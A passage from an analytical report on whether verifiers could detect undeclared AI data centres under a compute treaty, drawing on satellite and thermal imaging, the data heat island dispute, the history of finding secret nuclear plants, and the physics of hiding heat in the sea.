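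The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024 and knows the United States best. It also warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Most of the operators in the database announced their sites or applied for permits, so 46% is not a detection rate. It is unknown how often the same methods would find an operator who did neither.

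### Checking what operators say

Images are more useful for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and in late May builders were still covering them with what looks like concrete. What appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

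The federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. The company began to remove the extra turbines after residents complained. A satellite image from October shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines that regulators had approved by then.

The Memphis images also gave a reasonable estimate of the power supply. The local utility had said that one new substation would provide 150 megawatts. A third substation in the images was about the same size, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed this figure. Epoch AI's cooling model was less precise. It gave estimates from about 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a planned 300.

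In both places the analysts knew where to look and had a specific claim to check. A verifier would have the same advantages at a declared site, where an extra row of chillers or a new substation would be a good reason to send inspectors.

### Capacity is not consumption

Even an exact count of the coolers gives only the maximum power a site can use. Machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance, so average use is only 60–80% of capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, which makes estimates of consumption considerably less certain. If the cooling model gives 100 megawatts of IT power and could be off by a factor of up to 1.4, the true capacity is between 71 and 140 megawatts, and average consumption is between 43 and 112 megawatts.

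Estimates of a country's data-centre electricity use depend on how hard the sites are assumed to run. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study, estimated the electricity use of 403 American sites between May 2024 and April 2025. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, or about 16.1 gigawatts in total, and would have used 141 terawatt-hours running at full capacity all year. Dominici explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026) that the team could not observe how hard each building was running, so they multiplied the capacity by each of four assumed load factors.

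| Assumed average load, as a share of capacity | Electricity used in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 68 terawatt-hours |
| 0.58 (central estimate) | 82 terawatt-hours |
| 0.663 | 93 terawatt-hours |
| 0.70 | 99 terawatt-hours |

The central estimate is about 1.8% of American electricity use. An earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, covered the same 403 sites but used only the load factor of 0.663, so its estimate was 93.66 terawatt-hours. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 31 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.5 gigawatts. That is enough to run more than two million H100-equivalents and their cooling, so a verifier with only the list of buildings and their capacities could not tell whether that many chips were running.

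According to the study, the researchers began with 675 sites from a commercial data provider, which also supplied most of the capacity figures. They used satellite imagery to check locations and measure buildings, and for six sites without a capacity figure, they estimated it from floor area, climate and region. The study is therefore also weaker evidence for satellite methods than it may seem from *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026), which reports that the researchers identified the sites using satellite imagery.

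Floor area alone is a poor guide to how much electricity a data centre uses. The average site covers about 18,000 square metres in both Virginia and Wyoming, but Guidi and colleagues estimate that the average Wyoming site uses four times as much electricity.

### What a thermal camera measures

An infrared image might help to show how hard a site is working. Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a perfect emitter at temperature *T* radiates

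*M* = *σT*⁴

watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and *T* is in kelvin. At 300 kelvin this is 459 watts, and each extra degree adds about 6. A thermal sensor on a satellite measures this radiation, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, and converts it into a surface temperature. It works at night as well as by day, though not through cloud.

Air is nearly transparent at these wavelengths, so the sensor can detect radiation from the ground. But a gas that absorbs little radiation also emits little, so the sensor detects warm air poorly, and warm air carries away most of a data centre's heat. Suppose a site's coolers cover one hectare (10,000 square metres) and remove 100 megawatts of heat, or 10,000 watts per square metre. If the tops of the coolers are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they radiate only about 64 extra watts per square metre, less than 1% of the heat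 removed.

Cooling towers are even harder to detect by their heat, because evaporation removes heat without raising the water's temperature. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours, and the vapour can leave the tower little warmer than the surrounding air.

The sensor therefore measures the temperature of metal and roofing, and it is hard to work out the power from that. If the fans move twice as much air, the same heat warms the air half as much, so the cooler looks colder even though the computers are working just as hard. A thermal image is much more reliable for showing which coolers are running than for showing how many megawatts of heat they remove.

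Pixel size determines whether a thermal image can show a chiller's heat. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites are 100 metres across, so each covers a hectare. When a warm object fills only part of a pixel, the sensor records roughly the average temperature of the whole pixel. A chiller with a top of 30 square metres, 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, would warm a Landsat pixel by 0.03 °C, far less than the ordinary differences between grass, tarmac and roofs. A hundred such chillers would warm it by 3 °C. A pixel 3.5 metres across covers about 12 square metres, so a single chiller can stand out.

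The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, and launched another satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. In December 2025, it released an image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. SatVu's announcement does not compare the heat with metered power, so it is not evidence that anyone can measure a site's load this way. The image also records a single moment, so a verifier would need repeated images to tell whether a site normally runs at half load or just happened to be half idle when the satellite passed.

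### How quickly the heat spreads out

The same 100 megawatts becomes very hard to detect when averaged over a larger area.

| Area | Heat per square metre |
|---|---|
| One hectare of coolers | 10,000 watts |
| One square kilometre | 100 watts |
| A circle of 10 kilometres' radius (314 square kilometres) | 0.3 watts |

Sunlight delivers very roughly 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The data centre's heat is fifty times stronger than sunlight at the coolers, and about half as strong as sunlight when spread over a square kilometre. Over the large circle, a 0.2% change in how much sunlight the ground reflects would have more effect than the data centre.

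### The dispute over data heat islands

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) nevertheless reported warming over areas that large in *The data heat island effect*. They combined satellite records of land temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-metre cells, with a list of 8,472 data centres outside dense cities. For each site, they compared the land temperature after the data centre opened with its average over the preceding years. The land was on average 2.07 °C warmer, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C, and they found some warming up to 10 kilometres away. They estimated that the warming could affect more than 340 million people.

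The computers do not produce enough heat to cause such an effect, which would otherwise let verifiers find large data centres in free satellite data. Warming the whole circle by 2 °C would increase its infrared radiation by about 12 watts per square metre, or 3.8 gigawatts in total. The reported effect weakens with distance, to 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres and roughly 30% of its peak at 7 kilometres, so the average over the circle is about 0.65 °C. That still corresponds to 1.2 gigawatts, twelve times the output of a 100-megawatt site. This calculation is rough, because warm ground also heats the air and warm air returns some of the radiation. However, most of the 8,472 sites are probably much smaller than 100 megawatts, so their heat would fall even further short.

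A study of 12 data centres near Tokyo came to a similar conclusion in November 2026. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the study found warming on the scale Marinoni and colleagues described would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release. The researchers, led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, examined 13 years of thermal satellite images and compared the data centres with control sites, which let them separate the effect of the computers from other changes in the area.

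The sites of the new data centres were 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day than before construction, because the roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to see, the temperature directly above the buildings barely changed, and clusters several kilometres wide warmed by less than 0.3 °C. A verifier looking for hot spots in daytime images of this kind could therefore miss a working data centre because it was colder than the surrounding farmland.

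The Tokyo team also tested sites in dry and continental climates. There, the night-time warming began during construction, before any servers were running, and was similar to the warming around commercial buildings such as warehouses. David Smeulders, a professor of energy technology at Eindhoven, had already suggested in IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* that replacing vegetation with buildings might explain the warming in the earlier study.

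Marinoni and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In their data the temperature jumps when a site starts operating, but builders would have cleared the land many months earlier. However, the smallest change they report is a warming of 0.3 °C, which is hard to believe. Monthly temperatures vary naturally by a degree or more, so among thousands of sites some should have been cooler than usual when they opened. The lack of any cooling suggests that the way they selected or cleaned the data affected the result.

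Warming is still possible close to a large site or within a dense cluster. A gigawatt of data centres in 10 square kilometres would give off 100 watts per square metre, which is no longer small compared with sunlight. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* claimed in August 2026 that this kind of warming was happening in Slough. Even according to the Tokyo study, the air in dry climates can be slightly warmer, by less than 1 °C, within a few hundred metres downwind of concentrated cooling vents.

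## What the search for secret nuclear plants showed

Intelligence agencies have searched for secret nuclear plants since the 1940s by looking for power lines, cooling water and warm roofs, and by studying images taken from above. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or uranium enriched from its natural 0.7% uranium-235 to about 90%. Reactors always give off a lot of heat, and early enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity. Enrichment later became far more efficient, so the history of these searches includes a period when its energy use was obvious and a later one when that sign had nearly vanished.

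### Power lines in the Urals

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer working with the CIA, came across a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room of the Urals electricity grid, with a diagram of power stations and lines covering one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* explains that the CIA was interested because a plant's output of bomb material is proportional to the power it consumes.

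Reeves had controlled the flow of power around Boston. He recognised one station because the arrangement of its lines matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal, and he worked outwards from there. The work took five months and drew on more than a hundred Soviet publications, reports from returning prisoners of war and photographs from balloons. One book gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached not Sverdlovsk but Verkh Neyvinsk, where the CIA knew of an enrichment plant.

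In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and the estimate turned out to be about 10% too high. Reeves had also traced up to 100 megawatts to a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, but could not tell what the complex was for. The U-2's photographs showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

CIA economists were meanwhile trying to draw up an energy balance for the whole region. Reeves's task was easier because he knew which sites to examine and could count the power lines that fed them.

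Knowing how much power the plants used was not enough to work out how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American intelligence had reasonably accurate power figures by 1965 but was very unsure how efficient the plants were. It had also missed a new technology, the gas centrifuge, at the site Reeves measured. Soviet engineers started a pilot centrifuge plant there in 1957 and completed a full industrial one by 1964. That year, American intelligence judged that significant centrifuge production was unlikely because the Soviet Union had such a large complex of plants of the older type.

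### Following reactors by their heat

A reactor cannot make plutonium without releasing heat. Making each gram releases roughly a megawatt-day of heat from nuclear fission, so a reactor that makes 8 kilograms a year, about enough for one bomb, gives off an average of 22 megawatts.

Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear project, warned that steam from cooling towers would give away the first plutonium complex, especially in winter. He urged the government to build it beside a lake, which could absorb the heat without towers.

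Lakes and rivers do not hide the heat completely. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, showed that commercial satellites could detect vapour from large cooling towers, and noted that thermal images had already revealed warm water flowing from reactors. Analysts have used such signs to monitor North Korea's small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, whose location they already knew. Liu and Bermudez (2017), in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, judged that the reactor was very likely running because a plume of water, probably warm, was coming from its cooling outlet. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019) reported no steam, warm outflow or other sign that the reactor was operating.

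### How enrichment lost its energy signature

The older technology, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are about 1% lighter and pass through slightly more easily, but each stage changes the ratio of the isotopes by a factor of at most 1.004. A plant therefore needs thousands of stages, each with a compressor. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) give typical factors of 1.2 to 1.5 per stage, so even early centrifuges can reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages.

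Engineers measure the result in separative work units. Suppose a plant splits *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of enriched product and *W* kilograms of waste, and the shares of uranium-235 in the three are *x*_F, *x*_P and *x*_W. The separative work is

Δ*U* = *P* *V*(*x*_P) + *W* *V*(*x*_W) − *F* *V*(*x*_F), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture becomes purer, so Δ*U* measures how far the plant has separated the isotopes. It is measured in kilograms, not joules, and two plants can do the same separative work with very different amounts of energy. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 units of separative work, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Producing about 25 kilograms, enough for a bomb, takes roughly 5,000 units.

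Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work and modern centrifuges about 50, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At 5,000 units a year, diffusion would draw an average of 1.4 megawatts and centrifuges 29 kilowatts. Older centrifuges use more. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) put the difference between diffusion and centrifuges at only about tenfold, which would mean roughly 140 kilowatts for centrifuges.

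Centrifuges attracted attention as a route to secret production well before they were this efficient. A secret study for the US government, *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Hatch and Von Halle, 1960), presented designs for two hidden plants that could each make 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. One used existing centrifuges and needed 3 megawatts, and the other used a faster design not yet developed and needed 1 megawatt. Their figures work out at about 3,000 and 1,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, so the first plant was no more efficient than diffusion. But making so little uranium took little power, which Levin and colleagues considered the most important advantage for secrecy. Diesel generators could supply the plant, which would cover about half an acre. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had 44 acres under one roof.

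These figures help explain how the CIA could measure the power at Verkh Neyvinsk so well and still miss the centrifuges. The 15% margin of error on Reeves's estimate was 150 megawatts. Even at 1,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, that would be enough power for centrifuges to produce 1.3 million units a year, more than a third of what a 1,000-megawatt diffusion plant could produce. At today's 50 kilowatt-hours, it would be enough to produce seven times the diffusion plant's output.

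### Warm roofs and cool ones

Heat from a diffusion plant is easy to see. Bernstein examined Landsat thermal images of the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, where the machinery typically made the roofs at least 10–15 °C warmer than the air, and concluded that such images could very likely show whether a large plant was running. Because wind and countermeasures could still make the images misleading, he recommended using them to prompt inspections, not to replace them. Catherine Dill's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) applied the same idea to a Chinese plant whose status was uncertain. The plant's two long halls stood out in free thermal images, which suggested that it was still operating.

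Centrifuge plants are much cooler than diffusion plants. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write that a centrifuge plant typically uses 160 watts per square metre of floor, about the same as a restaurant, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. They conclude that infrared images cannot detect a centrifuge plant.

A test at Yongbyon largely supports them. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared monthly Landsat images of the centrifuge plant there with a United Nations panel's assessment that the plant ran continuously from February 2022 to February 2024. The heat pattern was strong in 12 of the months studied and weak or absent in 14, and 13 of those 14 fell within that period of operation. It was weak or absent in all eight winter months, although waste heat should stand out best in cold weather. Sunshine on the plant's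 dark roofs may therefore explain much of the pattern in the other months.

Better infrared cameras may reveal more at a known site. AFP's *New North Korean uranium plant in operation* (2014) relays a South Korean newspaper's report that infrared cameras had detected heat from new centrifuges at Yongbyon. The only source was an unnamed official. The US National Security Agency also searched intercepted telephone calls for the background noise of centrifuges, but had found no convincing evidence, according to an internal newsletter published by The Intercept.

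### How secret plants came to light

Iraq's programme before 1991 shows that even a plant that uses a lot of electricity can escape notice. Besides centrifuges, Iraq was using large electromagnets to separate isotopes. The United States had tried this method and abandoned it in the 1940s because it needed so much electricity. Foreign intelligence agencies had images of the main site, Tarmiya, but did not understand its purpose, and Iraq had hidden the site's large power supply from aerial view. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found no violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector described the programme, and inspectors photographed lorries carrying the magnets away. Procurement records later helped establish how much foreign companies had supplied.

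An exiled opposition group made Iran's plant at Natanz public in August 2002, when Iran had been working on centrifuges for more than 15 years. Commercial satellite images soon helped analysts work out what Iran was building there. IAEA inspectors visited in 2003 and took samples that contained traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some equipment had come from abroad. Investigators traced the equipment to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

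Western intelligence agencies had watched Iran's second major plant, Fordow, for several years before Iran declared it to the IAEA in September 2009. American, British and French leaders announced its existence a few days later, and inspectors confirmed its purpose that October. Officials said the evidence came from several kinds of source, and it is not publicly known whether an informant or an image came first. Fordow lies inside a mountain, but digging the tunnels left marks that satellites could photograph.

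American analysts had also noticed the Syrian building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not identify it, partly because it had no visible cooling tower. The decisive evidence was a set of photographs taken inside the building, which Israel obtained in 2007. They showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon, and intelligence on contacts between Syrian and North Korean nuclear officials supported that identification. Israel bombed the building that September. IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at the site the following year, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

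Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were not yet operating when they were discovered, so there was no waste heat to detect. Construction work, suppliers and people who knew about the projects could reveal the plants years before they would produce any.

North Korea put a centrifuge plant in the middle of Yongbyon, one of the most photographed nuclear sites in the world. Foreign governments already suspected an enrichment programme because of North Korea's procurement, but the plant became public only when North Korea showed it to visitors from Stanford University in 2010, as 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) recounts.

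Heat contributed to the search for a second plant. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (The Diplomat, 2018) reported that in eight winter images, the roof of a large hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, was clear of snow while nearby roofs were covered. The researcher Jeffrey Lewis, whose team studied the images, said they could not establish whether the building was an enrichment plant, and 38 North argued that it was not. In September 2024, North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall, which analysts matched to Kangson. The IAEA now describes the site as an enrichment facility, although its inspectors have not been allowed into North Korea since 2009. The snow-free roof was a sound clue, but a heated workshop could also have had one.

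Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the number of plants that remain secret is unknown. In a review of the Kangson evidence, the Institute for Science and International Security (2018) described a common view that North Korea had at least as much enrichment capacity outside Yongbyon as inside it.

### Kemp's argument and the replies

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that technology can no longer be the main barrier to nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues from the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help. The article, as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes a plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria,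 run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. Such a plant would need few imports that investigators could trace, and would release little heat or gas that they could detect. Kemp concludes that governments should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reviews ways of finding nuclear work from traces in the environment and reports that nobody has deployed a robust system for doing so. He thinks more research could help, but that long-term verification will have to rely on something else because simple countermeasures exist.

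The replies mostly concern how much follows from this. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins agrees that export controls have been porous, and reads Kemp as calling for a change of balance, not an end to controls. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp himself accepts that a state needs the ability to run a research programme as well as the right machine tools, and says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to run one.

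The exposed programmes suggest a stronger objection, that a plant can be hard to keep secret even if sensors cannot detect it. Levin and colleagues expected their small plants to need between 160 and 630 operating staff, any of whom might reveal the secret. Libya bought its centrifuges from Khan's network, and in 2003 Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying parts. This objection is weaker against the programme Kemp has in mind, because a state that made its own centrifuges would not need Khan's network, and a later design would need fewer staff.

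A centrifuge plant also needs uranium hexafluoride gas. Kemp (2008) suggested that the plants that make this gas might be easier to detect than the centrifuges, because escaping gas forms distinctive particles in the air. Wood, Glaser and Kemp recommended that inspectors track the gas from the factory onwards, but acknowledged that a state could defeat this by making the gas secretly as well.

### How far the comparison with computing goes

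The two activities need similar amounts of energy. The table uses one picojoule per operation for training and spreads all the work over a year.

| Activity | Energy | Average power over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 28 gigawatt-hours | 3.2 megawatts |
| A bomb's worth of uranium, by diffusion | 12.5 gigawatt-hours | 1.4 megawatts |
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 0.28 gigawatt-hours | 32 kilowatts |
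| A bomb's worth of uranium, by modern centrifuge | 0.25 gigawatt-hours | 29 kilowatts |

A computing run at the old American reporting threshold uses about twice as much energy as enriching uranium for one bomb by diffusion. A run at the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses about as much energy as a modern centrifuge plant would need to enrich the same amount of uranium, so a verifier enforcing that limit would face a problem that nuclear inspectors have not solved.

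Better chips would make hidden computations harder to detect. The energy per operation is falling quickly, as Google's buildings in Omaha show, so a fixed limit on operations becomes easier to reach in secret, just as enriching enough uranium for a bomb did. The comparison fails for an operator who wants to match the leading AI developers, because those developers keep using more computing. Chips also use much more power per square metre than centrifuges. A dense rack of AI servers draws over 100 kilowatts on a few square metres of floor, more per square metre than a diffusion plant, so even a small site needs a lot of cooling.

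Supply chains help whoever is verifying an AI agreement. Kemp's argument depends on centrifuges being a 1960s technology that ordinary workshops can now reproduce. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so a state is very unlikely to build its own supply in secret. Export controls and chip registers should therefore work better than export controls did for centrifuges, at least until more countries can make competitive chips. But these measures do not cover chips already sold to unknown owners.

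Computing, however, leaves no residue comparable to uranium particles, so inspectors lose one of their best tools. Those particles can cling to walls and equipment long after a plant has closed, and they provided evidence at both Natanz and Al Kibar. Once an operator has removed the chips from a computing site, an inspector might still find heavy cabling and cooling pipes, but these would not show what the chips had computed. Computing also has no equivalent of uranium hexafluoride, a specialised material that an operator must keep feeding into an enrichment plant, and the nearest substitute is electricity, which everyone uses.

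Uranium centrifuges and AI training runs both need power for as long as they operate, but a training run is easier to interrupt. Centrifuges are costly to stop and restart, according to the World Nuclear Association, whereas a training program can save its progress and resume later, losing little but time. A training run may also finish within months. Iran worked on centrifuges for 15 years before Natanz became public, which gave informants and foreign agencies many chances to discover the programme. A hundred-day training run offers far fewer, so a verifier would have to find the site while the operator was still building it or acquiring the chips.

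## How small or concealed a site can be before it is missed

Whether a verifier finds an undeclared site in time depends above all on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites with 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, at first assuming that the operator did not try to hide them. They conclude that a verifier could find most sites with 10,000 or more, mainly with satellites, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

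### From 100,000 chips to 100

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which is roughly what 110,000 American homes use. Smaller sites need less power, and their cooling equipment is more common. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of that equipment and shows how many of the roughly six million American commercial buildings have something similar.

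| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | American buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of tall cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | About 180,000 smaller buildings have a cooling tower of some kind |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | About 180,000 have central chillers |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Two to six cooling units with outdoor condensers | About 2.5 million have packaged air conditioning |

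The 10-megawatt site is easier to find than the first row suggests. It needs tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground, while most cooling towers on smaller buildings are compact rooftop units. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and large towers are unusual beside a building that small. By contrast, 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

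The chillers at a one-megawatt site look like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive exterior features. Photographs from aircraft show finer detail than satellite images, but they show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace. Electricity records are no more useful than these images for finding sites this small.

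### The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary

Koopmanschap and Barten base their size boundary on a satellite-image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses prove little, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about once in sixteen attempts. The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were ten, a classifier with a true detection rate of only 75% would find them all about once in eighteen attempts. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate.

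The sample had no missed site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the boundary, if a sharp one exists, could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure is based on one analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

### Where proposed treaties set their limits

Several proposed treaties would require a verifier to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list three that set thresholds for computing capacity: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the thresholds are easy to convert into numbers of H100s.

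| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Prohibition starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No separate capacity limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

Satellites might help enforce the two prohibitions, but every threshold for monitoring or licensing is well below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about as much power as five electric kettles.

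Limits on the total size of a training run lead to similar difficulties. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, which 100 H100s at full speed would complete in 117 days. A fourth proposal, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10²⁵, which 1,000 H100s would reach in the same time.

The thresholds may also have to fall. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. They also estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 0.4 megawatts in two years. Today that run needs a site large enough for satellites to find, but by then it would fit in one of a size that Clymer's classifier missed.

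### Hiding the heat

A determined operator can make a site harder to detect by moving its heat elsewhere, spreading it over a larger area or delaying its release, but cannot get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out.

An operator gains very little by delaying the release of heat. Storing one day's heat from a 10-megawatt site in water that warms by 20 °C takes about 10,000 cubic metres of water, or four Olympic swimming pools. After that day the store is full, and the operator has to release heat as fast as the computers produce it. Moving the heat into a river, the sea or the ground can weaken the heat signal much more, but the pipes, pumps and building work leave signs of their own.

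### Data centres under the sea

The sea can absorb far more heat than any data centre produces, and companies have already run computers in it. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers, drawing 240 kilowatts, on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. The site would consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed, and would give off 150–200 megawatts of heat.

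To estimate how much the pods would warm the sea, they divide the heat by the heat capacity of the water that flows past:

Δ*T* = *P* / (*cvwh*).

Here *P* is the heat in watts and *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about 4 million joules. The current moves at *v* metres per second, and the heat mixes through a layer *w* metres wide and *h* metres deep, so *vwh* is the volume of water that passes each second.

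A current of 0.17 metres per second carries 170 cubic metres of water per second through a layer 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. If 200 megawatts of heat enters that layer, the water warms by 0.3 °C. Sea-surface temperature already varies naturally by 0.3–0.5 °C. Coastal currents are usually much faster, and at 0.5 metres per second the warming would be only 0.1 °C. The heat would also have to rise to the surface from about 35 metres down, the depth of the Hainan modules.

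Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts of heat released into still water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet, would warm the surface by 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes little with the water below. A thermal search of lakes and inlets could therefore find a site of that size.

A verifier could average many images to reveal a faint, constant warm patch of water. Averaging a hundred independent images would reduce random variation of 0.4 °C to 0.04 °C. But clouds often block the view, and averaging would not remove small permanent temperature differences between neighbouring patches of water.

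Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres, but that station generates about 5,900 megawatts of electricity and releases roughly twice that as heat, from a single outlet at the surface. SatVu's sharper thermal images would not help much, because the satellite lacks the two infrared channels that analysts use to correct sea temperatures for water vapour in the air.

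### Listening for transformers

Sound travels well in water, and the transformers at a seabed site would hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues put the combined source level at 127–147 decibels on the underwater scale, at one metre. They assume that the level falls by 15 log₁₀ *r* decibels at a distance of *r* metres, and that a sensor can detect the hum down to about 75 decibels.

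At the lowest estimate of its loudness, the sound can lose 52 decibels before it fades into the background, which gives a range of about 3 kilometres. At the highest, it can lose 72 decibels, which gives about 60 kilometres. Shallow water absorbs more sound over long distances than this formula accounts for, so Teague and colleagues consider 5–20 kilometres more realistic.

A coastal state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the shore, so a foreign verifier would probably need permission to place sensors close enough to a site there. Naval long-range listening networks are of little use because they rely on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound much further than shallow coastal water does.

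Recognising the source of the sound is harder than hearing it, because ships' generators, pumping stations and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies, and a single wind turbine can be louder than the whole data centre. To confirm what was there, the verifier would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar. Teague and colleagues suggest that an agreement should provide for such surveys or for shared underwater microphones, because a state's refusal would itself arouse suspicion.

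### Why building and repair would give it away

An underwater site is easiest to detect while ships are working above it. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop broadcasting. Teague and colleagues also assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure-resistant hulls the pods need, and analysts already use satellite images to follow work at shipyards.

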